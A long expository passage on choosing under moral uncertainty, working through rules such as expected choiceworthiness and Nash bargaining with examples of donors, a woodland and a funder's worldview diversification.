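| | Rescue (0.5) | Welfare (0.3) | Future (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Clinic | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Half of each | 65 | 65 | 60 |

On every theory, splitting the money evenly between the two places scores a little above the average of giving it all to one and giving it all to the other, because the first half of the money does more good in either place than the second half would.

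### Following the most credible theory

Farah could act on the theory she finds most credible, the rescue theory, and give everything to the clinic. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) supported this rule in *In defence of my favourite theory*, arguing that it leads to consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories. They thought its main rivals either are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump or need a non-arbitrary way to make such comparisons.

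But Farah does not think the clinic is more likely than research to be the best plan. The welfare and future theories both favor research, and her credences in them add up to 0.5. The clinic wins only because those two theories are counted separately.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think this problem is fatal. Suppose Farah notices that the rescue theory comes in two versions, one of which gives children priority over adults. Both favor the clinic, and she finds them equally credible. Her credence in each is now 0.25, so the welfare theory becomes her favorite at 0.3 and she should fund research, even though she has learned nothing that counts against the clinic.

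Gustafsson and Torpman propose that two versions of a moral view count as one theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who is 98 percent sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions of this view, and 2 percent in utilitarianism. If the 98 versions might disagree in some rare future case, they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then her favorite theory because she has more credence in it than in any other, and she must follow it even when all 98 versions agree that what it recommends is wrong.

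One could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, but that would still ignore how much is at stake. It would also never let Farah choose half of each, because none of her theories ranks that plan best. MacAskill and colleagues use an example to show why such a plan can be sensible. Rebecca is evenly split between two views of the good life, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realization. She could live for pleasure alone, live in studious seclusion, or take a middle path that gives up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She should obviously take the middle path, even though she is certain that it is not the best life.

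In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) turned against the rule he had defended because of an objection about plans. The objections above did not persuade him. He thinks the complaint about Tracy assumes either that people should do what is most likely to be right, which leads to money pumps, or that her 98 versions belong together, in which case one could count them as a single theory.

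Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, P and Q, and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. If the argument supports P, they will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on P and 1 on Q, and a cautious option, worth 4 on both. If it supports Q, they will face the same choice with the theories reversed. Someone who follows their favorite theory will choose the bold option in both cases. If P is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument supports P, making the bold option worth 5, and a 40 percent chance that it supports Q, making the bold option worth 1. The bold plan is therefore worth 3.4 on average, while the cautious plan is worth 4. The calculation is the same if Q is true, so the bold plan is worse than the cautious one on both theories.

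The mistake is like giving up 4 units of X for a unit of Y on Monday, then refusing to give up 2 units of X for a unit of Y on Tuesday. Acting boldly makes sense in the first case only if a point on Q counts for less than half a point on P, and in the second only if it counts for more than two points on P. No fixed exchange rate between the theories justifies both choices. The person could avoid the loss by sticking to the cautious plan from the start, but Gustafsson objects that they would then have to ignore the new argument when it came.

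### Adding up the scores

Farah can take account of both her credences and the scores by calculating each plan's expected choiceworthiness. For a plan A, credences p₁ to pₙ and scores s₁(A) to sₙ(A), it is

EC(A) = p₁s₁(A) + p₂s₂(A) + … + pₙsₙ(A).

For research, this gives a score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 57. The clinic scores 58 and an even split scores 64, so Farah should divide the money equally.

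The main argument for this rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. We can assign probabilities to moral theories even if each is necessarily true or necessarily false, because we can do the same with mathematical claims. For example, if you haven't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π, an offer to pay you a dollar if it is 7 is worth about 10 cents to you.

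People may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone might be certain that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether a chicken is one. Her doubt could be about what chickens experience or about which experiences make a creature a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

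Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point to a more important difference. A gambler can measure every result at a casino table in dollars, but moral theories do not come with a shared unit for measuring outcomes.

If Farah can find one, the rule gives her a single ordering of her options, at least when each theory ranks all of them. Her credence in a theory, multiplied by the size of its units, is then a weight like the 5 in the donor's function x + 5y, except that a good argument can change it.

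Some theories leave pairs of options unranked, as Nina did with her two careers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness no matter how one fills in the missing rankings. Farah's overall ranking could therefore have gaps if one of her theories does.

### What is a point worth?

Farah scored each theory from 0 to 100 for convenience, but she could have scored the future theory from 0 to 1,000. Multiplying its scores by ten changes the totals to 237 for research, 76 for the clinic and 172 for half of each, so research wins.

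That would be absurd if she had only changed the units, as when someone measures a room in centimeters instead of meters. But the larger numbers could also reflect a belief that far more is at stake if the future theory is true, and then they should affect her decision. The numbers are the same either way, so Farah needs a basis other than the scores for comparing the theories.

Moral theories seldom provide an exchange rate between their units of value. Gustafsson gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices, because a single act hardly changes the average for billions of people, but any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

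MacAskill and colleagues think that theories can share a scale of choiceworthiness that belongs to none of them, much as two people can disagree about a mountain's height while both measuring it in meters. On this view, two versions of utilitarianism can recommend the same acts even though everything matters ten times as much on one of them. Gustafsson replies that no argument for utilitarianism supports one of these versions over the other. Farah would therefore have to assign credences to them arbitrarily instead of picking an arbitrary exchange rate.

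Another approach derives the exchange rates between Farah's theories from her overall rankings of her options. A version of Harsanyi's theorem makes this possible if her rankings under uncertainty satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and never go against all her theories at once. But many different sets of rankings meet these conditions, and Farah wanted a rule because she did not know how to rank her options.

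She could also rescale each theory's scores so that every theory has equal influence. The simplest way is to set each theory's worst plan at 0 and its best at 1. Research and the clinic then tie at 0.5, and half of each scores about 0.59. Multiplying the future theory's scores by ten no longer changes the result. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average, but only for theories that cannot be compared directly. Equalizing the variance also favors half of each.

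Baker (2024) objects in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that giving views equal influence is sometimes unreasonable. Suppose someone is evenly split between Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give away much of what they have and Dudeism, a mock religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. This person's choices matter a great deal if Singer is right, but very little if Dudeism is. Equalizing the scores would treat a relaxing evening as seriously as a child's life. Gustafsson adds that these methods also require the bold plan in his example if they are applied only to the options available at the time.

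Some theories may only rank the options, without indicating how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. On each theory, a plan gains a point for every plan it beats and loses a point for every plan that beats it, and Farah multiplies the result by her credence in that theory. All three of her plans then score zero. The compromise had an advantage only because it was better than a midpoint between the other two, and a ranking does not show this.

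### When an unlikely theory takes over

If the future theory's scores are multiplied by ten, it determines Farah's choice even though she thinks it is probably false. As with Heiyau and the insects, even a tiny credence in the theory would determine her choice if the stakes were high enough.

Some theories seem to involve infinite stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone slight harm. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 percent credence in a theory that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying scores minus infinity on that theory, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die.

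Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and in others on which each option is infinitely good. The rule then cannot rank the options, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks" it. Their main answer is that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since nobody can be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They expect whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty to solve it for moral uncertainty too.

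MacAskill and colleagues also question the way Doug compares the theories. He assumed that a life has the same value on both, which makes a lie infinitely bad on the absolute theory. He could instead assume that a lie is equally bad on both. Saving a life would then be worth infinitely more on utilitarianism than on the absolute theory, where lives would matter only for breaking ties between options with the same number of lies. They find this comparison less natural, but under the rule Doug should still lie if he gives utilitarianism on this scale even a ninety-ninth of his credence in the absolute theory.

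Baker doubts that solutions from decision theory will carry over. One solution caps an agent's utility function, so that nothing can matter more than a certain amount. But Doug can't impose a cap on moral theories that don't have one. On a theory that adds up well-being, one more happy child adds the same value however many there already are, and the rule breaks down if Doug gives such a theory any credence. He also can't dismiss every version of a theory on which the stakes are enormous. Such a version agrees with the ordinary one about which acts are right and why, so little evidence could count against it. Baker warns that people who accepted the rule anyway would have to look for theories with ever higher stakes, and would end up studying comparative religion and mysticism.

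High but limited stakes are easier to deal with, because a person can work out how much credence a view needs before its stakes settle the matter. MacAskill and colleagues do a rough version of this calculation for Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They put the cost of saving a child's life through a good charity at about $3,200. Most people would agree that someone in a rich country should pay that much to save a child from drowning, and MacAskill and colleagues think this is true even if the money brought only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. If so, keeping the money when Singer is right is at least ten times as bad a mistake as giving it away when he is wrong. A credence of about 0.1 in his view is then enough to make giving the better choice.

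The duty to pay becomes much less obvious if Singer has only a one in a hundred chance of being right. Someone who puts the chance below 1 percent may keep the money if the stakes are less than a hundred times higher if he is right than if he is wrong. So the mere possibility that Singer is right doesn't settle what to do, and a person still has to judge how good his argument is.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces both the problem of comparing theories and the problem of high stakes to how people assign the scores. On this account, Farah should ask how much she would want research to get the money, supposing that the future theory is true, rather than how much value that theory gives research. Her answers would all be her own desires, so they would be easier to compare. They could also be more moderate, since she might accept that a theory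 gives research astronomical value without wanting it astronomically much. It is debatable whether she would then be taking the theory seriously enough.

### Bargaining over the same gift

Farah can also use the Nash formula from the previous section, with her credences as exponents. If the disagreement point is zero for every theory, research scores

20^0.5 × 90^0.3 × 100^0.2 ≈ 43.

The clinic scores about 39 and an even split about 64, so she should again divide the money. Multiplying the future theory's scores by ten raises all three products by the same factor, about 1.6, so her choice stays the same.

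Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that maximizing this product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of each theory's gains, so a tenfold increase in one theory's scores adds the same amount to every plan's total. This protects Farah from a theory with inflated scores, but it also means that she can't give the future theory more influence even if she believes its stakes are ten times as high.

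But the disagreement point can change Farah's choice. Suppose she decides that the rescue theory should get at least 60 whatever happens. Its gain from the clinic then falls from 100 to 40, and its gain from dividing the money falls from 65 to 5. Research would leave it below its guarantee, so she rules that out. The clinic now scores about 25, and dividing the money scores about 18. If Farah is willing to leave the choice to chance, a lottery that picks the clinic with a 59 percent chance and otherwise divides the money scores about 30.

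Each rule therefore leaves Farah with something to decide.

| Rule | Farah's choice | What she has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible theory | Clinic | Credences, and what counts as one theory |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Half of each, or research if the future theory's scores are ten times as large | Credences, scores and a common scale |
| Give each theory the same range | Half of each | Credences, scores and which plans to include |
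| Bargain by the Nash formula | Half of each, or the clinic if the rescue theory is guaranteed 60 | Credences, scores and a disagreement point |

These decisions differ in kind. Farah can get her credences wrong and can improve them by reading and arguing, but she can't check the guarantee of 60 that way, because the bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor.

### Working through a decision

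A careful person in Farah's position could proceed as follows.

1. List the plans, including compromises, and work out what each would actually bring about. Kaczmarek and colleagues show why this matters with a flooded mine, where 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft completely saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Someone torn between two views about the worth of a canary might divide the bricks between the shafts, but the debris would then kill every animal. Leaving both shafts open would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

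2. Score the plans on one theory at a time. Farah should check the gaps between her scores as well as their order, because the case for dividing the money depends on them. If a theory supports only a ranking, she should not invent precise numbers for it.

3. Set the credences before calculating any totals, so that a favorite plan cannot influence them. Versions of a theory that agree about all the plans can share one column.

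4. Compare the stakes directly. Farah could ask whether it would be a worse mistake to fund only the clinic if the future theory is true, or to fund only research if the rescue theory is true, and roughly how much worse. Her present scores imply that the two mistakes are about equally bad, since the gaps are 90 and 80 points. If she doesn't believe that, she should change the scale.

5. Try more than one rule. Farah gets half of each from expected choiceworthiness, from equal ranges and from bargaining from zero, which is some reassurance. If the rules disagree, she should find the assumption responsible. Baker notes that there is as yet no accepted theory of how to choose when one is unsure which rule is right.

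6. Change each assumption until the answer changes. Under expected choiceworthiness, half of each is best as long as Farah's credence in the rescue theory is between about 0.41 and 0.57, if she divides the rest between the other two theories in the same proportion as before. With her original credences, it is best as long as she multiplies the future theory's scores by something between 0.4 and about 1.9. In the bargain, and leaving lotteries aside, the clinic overtakes it once the rescue theory's guarantee rises above about 54.

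7. Spend any remaining effort on the assumptions that could change the decision. Farah's choice would survive small changes in her credences, but merely doubling the future theory's scores would be enough to send all the money to research. She would therefore learn more by thinking about how much is at stake for future people than by asking whether her credence in the future theory should be 0.2 or 0.22. Once she has settled on an exchange rate, she should write it down and use it for her next gift too, unless she finds a reason to change it.

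## How long can someone explore before deciding what they value?

Farah could spend years reading about future people before she gave any money away. Wei Dai planned to try any promising way of working out his preferences, and he set no end date. He also didn't say what would count as a method working, so it is hard to know when to stop.

Suppose Tess has inherited an old wood beside a town that is short of homes. A housing charity wants to buy it, cut down the trees and build forty cheap houses. Tess wants people to have homes, but she also cares about the wood, and she doesn't know which should take priority. If she looks into the question, she might discover a moral fact, such as whether a wood can matter even if nobody enjoys it. She might instead learn what she already wants, or form a new commitment.

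*Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, an essay on LessWrong, helps separate these possibilities. Descriptive uncertainty is about how best to describe the values a person has. People cannot observe the mental processes behind their reactions, so Tess may believe she loves the wood when she actually loves the memory of walking there with her grandfather. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether she would give up a value if she knew more. In the essay's example, people who want to jail anyone who eats five-sided fruit would change their minds if they learned that the fruit made people happier and did no harm. Intrinsic uncertainty is a conflict between parts of the mind that no fact about the world would settle. It ends only if an argument persuades most of those parts, or if the person changes so much that one side loses its influence.

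One reader thought "not finished computing" was a better name for the last condition, because in some models the brain always reaches a choice eventually. The essay's author replied that people can act and still be in conflict about whether they acted rightly. The author worked on preventing human extinction but also had strong intuitions that reducing suffering mattered most. This conflict had been reducing their motivation and showed no sign of ending.

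Tess may not be able to tell which condition she is in, because a lack of information and a deep conflict can each feel like the other. *Value uncertainty* (2020) warns against mistaking such a conflict for a lack of information. Dana, for example, values both maximizing welfare and respecting people's rights absolutely. If she tries to find out which of these she "really" values, she will be looking for an answer that doesn't exist.

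None of the three kinds clearly covers someone who thinks that one moral theory is true and wants to know which. A reader raised this, and the author answered that people would first have to explain what it means for a moral theory to be true. Dai wanted to know what his preferences were or ought to be, so his plan didn't depend on an answer, but how long he should explore does.

### What is it worth to find out?

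Exploring can prevent terrible mistakes. MacAskill and colleagues point out that earlier generations defended slavery and the subjection of women with moral views that seemed like common sense at the time. It would be surprising if people today were the first to have broadly correct views. They also calculate the value of moral information as the expected score of the best choice after learning, minus the expected score of the best choice now.

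Suppose keeping the wood scores 0. Building scores 10 if only people matter, and −20 if the wood matters for its own sake. Tess is 80% confident that only people matter. The expected choiceworthiness of building is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she should build if she has to decide today.

If she could find out for certain first, she would build only if the wood did not matter for its own sake. Her expected score would then be 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the answer is worth 4 points to her. If each year of delay lowers the score by 1 point because families stay in bad housing, she should be willing to wait up to four years for the answer.

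No amount of study will make Tess certain. Suppose her inquiry has a three in four chance of reaching the right answer, whichever answer is right. The chance that the result favors the wood is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. If it does, her credence that the wood matters would rise to about 0.43, the expected score of building would fall to about −2.9, and she would keep the wood. A 35 percent chance of avoiding that loss is worth 1 point, or one year's delay. If the inquiry were right less than two times in three, she would build regardless of the result, so the inquiry would be worth nothing to her.

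Tess has to delay building to get this information only because no one can restore an old wood after felling it. If she could restore it fully, she could build now and study while the families lived in their houses.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to a foundation with $10 million to spend. Every $100 can buy either mosquito nets that provide a year of healthy human life or campaigning that keeps 3,800 hens out of cages for a year. The foundation's leader is 99 percent sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, and gives a 1 percent chance to the view that a year out of a cage for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets look better, but learning for certain which view is right would be worth up to $3.7 million to her. If the philosophical literature is right 90 percent of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million. At 75 percent this falls to about $300,000,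 and at 70 percent to nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues also work out how long someone might study ethics before starting a career. In their example, Sophie can become an aid worker and save a hundred lives, or a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 percent each. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and a 5 percent chance that they matter equally. To learn the answer for certain, she should be willing to give up just over sixteen of her forty working years. They do not think she should study for that long, because she might learn most of what she needs in a few years and people often do the most good late in their careers.

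The sixteen-year figure also depends on an assumption about scale. The example holds the value of helping her family fixed, so if everyone matters equally, strangers matter a hundred times more than she thought. If she instead holds the value of a stranger's life fixed, so that her family matters a hundred times less than she thought, the same calculation gives about three and a half months. MacAskill and colleagues accept that both ways of comparing views can be reasonable in similar cases about animals. Someone who has not settled how to compare moral views therefore cannot use this method to work out how long to spend comparing them.

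MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people use their own record to estimate how reliable an inquiry is. Someone who has studied ethics for a year can look at how often they changed their mind and how much difference it made. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence instead of learning. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often react too strongly to new arguments, but add that overconfidence and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

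But an inquiry can be reliable only if there is something to be right about, whether a moral fact or a fact about Tess herself. If she knows everything relevant about the wood and the families and is still torn, no percentage measures her chance of getting the answer right. *Value uncertainty* suggests that even people who deny that there are objective moral facts have reasons to keep learning. They might be wrong, and they may care what they would value if they were wiser and better informed.

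### Asking a wiser self

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines how someone might discover what philosophers call their idealized values. In his example, Tess could live in a comfortable house by a lake for as long as she liked, with an AI adviser that knew every school of philosophy. She could run simulations in which copies of her grew up in other families or came across the same books in a different order, and then read their reports. Whatever she finally concluded would be her idealized values.

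Joe Carlsmith was once inclined to think that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it. This view explains how people can be wrong about what matters to them even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. For example, a man may be devoted to making his puppy happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

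Carlsmith came to doubt that an idealized self could settle what a person should value, because there may be many such selves and they may disagree. If one copy of Tess meets the families first and another spends her first year studying the wood, they could reach opposite conclusions even though both eventually learn the same facts. A mind that knew everything would also be very unlike Tess. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light among tiny mirrors to a world of happy puppies. This being can't explain the appeal to him, and he can't tell whether it has understood something wonderful or just become alien to him.

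Tess would have to choose which idealized self to trust. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An idealized self who has read it will probably think it opened her eyes, while one who hasn't may regard it as brainwashing. Tess cannot decide whether to include the novel without relying on her own view of altruism, which is one of the things she wanted to check.

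Tess could use her present attitudes to choose a method of reflection, but they may conflict about methods too, and she would have no way to correct them. Or she could ask which method her idealized self would choose. A bad method could pass this test, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing. More thinking time doesn't help either, because if ten copies of Tess reflect for a thousand years, she can always ask why it wasn't a hundred copies for a million years.

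Suppose, finally, that Tess is already fully informed and believes she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. The rule gives her no guidance, so she still has to make up her mind. Carlsmith concludes, in a passage Gloor quotes, that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". Sartre and Chang also thought that some choices require more than discovery.

Carlsmith's argument shows that no idealized self has automatic authority over Tess, but it leaves open whether she could learn from them. Carlsmith thinks a person's idealized selves might agree about a lot, and he would happily use them as advisers. If nearly all of Tess's copies kept the wood, whatever they read first, she would have a good reason to keep it. The argument has less force for someone who believes in independent moral facts, because they can judge a method by whether it is likely to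 find those facts.

One of Carlsmith's readers suggested a more modest approach, in which a person makes small improvements and lets each improved self choose the next. Tess could begin by getting some sleep and putting off her other worries. That is sensible, but after fixing the obvious problems, she will still have to choose between methods that favor different parts of her.

### Adopting a goal

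Gloor describes what making such a choice might involve in his account of how people adopt life goals. A life goal, in his sense, is something a person wants to achieve for its own sake and pursues strategically. They try not to lose interest in it, care about it in every part of their life, and look for better ways to achieve it. A doctor may work hard to save patients but never think about saving lives outside the hospital, for example by giving to charities that fight poverty. Gloor would say this doctor has a life plan but not a life goal.

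He thinks people choose life goals much as they choose between skiing and a weekend at home. They imagine each future and keep changing how they describe it until one feels right. Someone who decides to ski may come to see the cold as a chance to build resilience and the warm house as boring. Similarly, if Tess imagined herself as a protector of wild places, the long fight with the town council might come to seem meaningful.

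Gloor admits that people can use the same freedom to rationalize. He describes a woman with agoraphobia, a fear of leaving safe places, whose life goal is to spend happy moments near her house. The goal looks more like a way of coping than something she wants for its own sake, but he finds it hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. So feeling that a goal is right is weak evidence that someone has chosen well.

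A person can also have an indirect life goal, such as acting on whatever they would conclude after long reflection under good conditions. This is close to Dai's plan. Gloor considers it already a commitment, because it gives future reflection priority over present convictions.

Carrying out the plan would require more commitments. Tess would have to decide whether to be alone in the house by the lake, since loneliness could distort her thinking but companions would influence it. Gloor credits Dai himself with observing that people's moral discussions are closely connected to competition for resources and status. Without that competition, Tess might think more honestly, or she might adopt values that could never motivate her in ordinary life. Gloor asks why someone who can make these decisions before reflecting cannot also decide some moral questions directly.

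Dai reasonably answers that people are often better judges of a procedure than of its result. Two neighbors who disagree about whether a man is guilty can still agree that the witnesses should testify separately. But this doesn't help Tess when the choice of procedure affects the result and she has no independent reason to prefer one procedure.

Gloor does not think there is a correct moment to stop exploring. He compares moral views to mountains. If Tess sees mostly fog, she should keep looking. If the fog clears and she sees several mountains but feels drawn to none, she also loses little by looking further. But if she has already found one she wants to climb, she would have to give up something she cares about to start again with an open mind.

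Gloor answers an imaginary critic who finds such a choice arbitrary by pointing out that "athletic fitness" can mean the fitness of a marathon runner or of a sprinter. An athlete can train for one while knowing that others reasonably prefer the other. The comparison is less convincing when a choice affects other people. If Tess keeps the wood, forty families will not get homes there, and they may want a better explanation than that she felt drawn to particular values.

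### Acting before the answer

Someone still exploring what they value can act before reaching a final answer. Dai could say that Tess should keep the wood this year, give some money to the housing charity and review the question next spring. That would be a real decision, based on the best view she has now, and she could still change it later. Farah could do the same by giving away a tenth of her money each year.

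This works well when a choice is easy to reverse or divide, but less well for the wood. Keeping the wood leaves more options open than felling it, so if Tess always chooses whatever keeps her options open, she will never build. The families will lose every year, even though she has never concluded that the wood matters more than they do. Waiting has irreversible effects too. A child who spends ten years in a damp apartment doesn't get those years back, and the charity may spend its money elsewhere.

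Some choices also change the values a person will later use to judge them. Someone who is unsure whether to have a child cannot have one on a trial basis. They will probably love the child and be glad of the decision if they become a parent, but they may also come to value their freedom and be glad of that if they don't. Because they could end up approving of either choice, the expectation of being glad later does not favor one over the other. They also cannot postpone the decision forever, because they will eventually be too old to have a child.

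Values can change during a delay for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. *Value uncertainty* mentions misinformation, changes in hormones and the example set by attractive or high-status people. If Tess waits until she is sixty, she may find the choice easy only because she no longer cares about one side of it.

A sensible explorer would therefore set a deadline and list what could change their mind before then. Tess might spend a year talking to the families, asking an ecologist about the wood and reading the best arguments about whether nature matters for its own sake. She could also ask the charity whether twenty houses would fit in the field next to the trees. If she is still torn after that, another year of the same inquiries probably won't help, and she should choose. She can decide what happens to this wood without deciding how many houses would justify felling any other.

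### Can a whole society keep exploring?

William MacAskill thinks humanity should put off choosing an ideal society. In *Viatopia* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, he considers how people should prepare for AI systems far more capable than any human. He expects these systems to bring decisions that could shape the future indefinitely. He argues against aiming for a utopia, because people in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would be like, and their descendants have found their visions appalling. But he also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time would not be enough, since people would have no way to decide which of many huge problems to tackle first.

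MacAskill proposes that society should aim for "viatopia", a condition from which it can steer itself toward a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see the value of a good education. Viatopia might include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which a society that is safe from disaster takes time to work out what a good life is.

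In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill compared this to the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks set a way of making decisions while leaving room for experiment. He opposes giving any one person or group control of the process. He thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect well because nobody argues with them.

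People can often agree on an intermediate state more easily than on a final goal, but viatopia still favors some values over others. Someone has to decide what makes one argument better than another. A religious community that considers the most important questions settled may see a long public debate about them as a loss, like the person in Gloor's comparison who has already found a mountain.

Even a society that reflected well might not come to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. People today agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could break down once everyone has plenty of both and has to decide what to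 use them for.

The comparison assumes that nothing, such as moral facts, draws the walkers toward the same place. Forethought replies that people might find the true moral view so strange that they would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning about it. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably not give the money away just because a wiser version of themselves concluded that the partner deserved no special treatment. If there are no moral facts, disagreement seems even more likely. Two people who both believed that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest and what kinds of brain or machine best produce them.

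Better advice might not lead people to agree either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may do the same with AI systems. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because it often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens on factory farms cannot do.

Forethought therefore puts more hope in trade than in agreement. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, people with ordinary moral views might shape the Milky Way as they wish and leave the other reachable galaxies to people who want to create as much well-being as possible. Each group could then get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. But the groups would need to know what they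 wanted before making such a deal, because dividing up galaxies could be very hard to undo.

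## What happened when a large funder divided its money among worldviews?

Coefficient Giving, a large funder known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has spent about ten years dividing money among rival views of what matters most. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It recommends grants, and its donors make the final decisions. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, although Coefficient Giving (2025) said when it changed its name that it was advising a growing range of other donors.

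The funder's policy is worldview diversification: it gives substantial resources to each of several plausible worldviews without ranking all possible grants on one scale. A worldview is a mixture of moral values, factual beliefs and habits of reasoning. For example, someone may prefer funding malaria nets over efforts to prevent human extinction because they care less about people who don't exist yet, or because they distrust forecasts about the distant future. They may not know which of these reasons explains their preference.

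### From an essay to separate pools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the policy in a 2016 essay. He conceded that there was a case for acting on the organization's best guess alone, which would have meant funding only animal welfare, only global health or only the prevention of global catastrophes.

The organization's estimates show why acting on a best guess would send all the money to one cause. In 2016 it estimated that $100 spent on malaria nets could save about one year of human life, and that the same amount spent persuading companies to stop caging hens would do as much good as giving hens 10,000 extra years of life. The campaigns are then 100 times better than the nets if a human year is worth 100 hen-years, but worthless if hens don't matter. The two would be about equal only if a human year were worth about 10,000 hen-years.

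Karnofsky rejected the best-guess approach but did not yet have a formula for dividing the money. Under a plan proposed in early 2018, separate pools of capital would serve the long-term future, people alive now or soon, and both people and animals over the same shorter period. Until then, the organization had used a single benchmark to decide whether to make a grant or save the money. A grant to prevent pandemics would now compete only with other uses of the long-term pool.

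Staff members were to write down their confidence in each worldview and compare answers, and then the donors would set the shares. Karnofsky expected the long-term pools to get at least half of the available capital. He also wanted to reserve about 10 percent for what he called straightforward charity, such as the programs GiveWell recommends. Other board members supported this because they worried about deceiving themselves when so much of the remaining work was ambitious and hard to check. The plan called for a substantial amount for farm animals but did not specify a share.

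The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews. Their respective priorities are measurably improving people's lives, often those of the very poor; preventing global catastrophes; speeding up science and technology; and including animals among those who count. The organization divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard."

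### Which of the reasons require more than one ordering?

One reason for dividing the money is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, and the first unit achieves 5 in the best worldview and 1 in any of the others. Giving all ten units to the best worldview achieves 10, while giving one unit to each achieves 14 (5 + 9).

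That is a good argument for spreading money around, but it assumes a single ordering, because the numbers put all ten worldviews on one scale. If every tenfold increase in funding doubles the result, a funder who trusted that scale would do best to give a little over half the money to the best worldview and about 5 percent to each of the others, rather than divide it equally. This achieves about 15.7.

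Option value doesn't require several orderings either. An organization that already has staff and contacts in many fields can expand quickly when its views change. Tess had a similar reason to leave the wood standing while she decided, and she could have calculated the value of the delay on a single scale. A single ordering can also account for the other practical benefits Coefficient Giving mentions, such as applying lessons from one field to another and attracting staff with different values.

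Coefficient Giving considers incomparability the most compelling reason to divide its money among worldviews, though it admits that the reason is philosophically controversial. The same difficulty gave Sophie either sixteen years or a few months to study ethics. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to the view that a year of human life is worth 100 hen-years and the view that it is worth a million. The hen campaigns are about fifty times better than the nets if the funder holds the value of a human year fixed, but about fifty times worse if it holds the value of a hen-year fixed.

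The funder could still choose a rate and keep to it, which is what Fallenstein would advise.

Karnofsky argued from fairness. He thought that if people with different worldviews did not yet know which of them would control a fortune, they would agree that whoever got it should fund the others' best projects too. With strongly diminishing returns, the person who got it might achieve only half of what they could have, but each of the others would be far better off than if they had been left out. Armstrong used similar reasoning about the aircraft carrier to argue for fixed weights, so people bargaining in ignorance might agree on a single ordering instead of separate pools.

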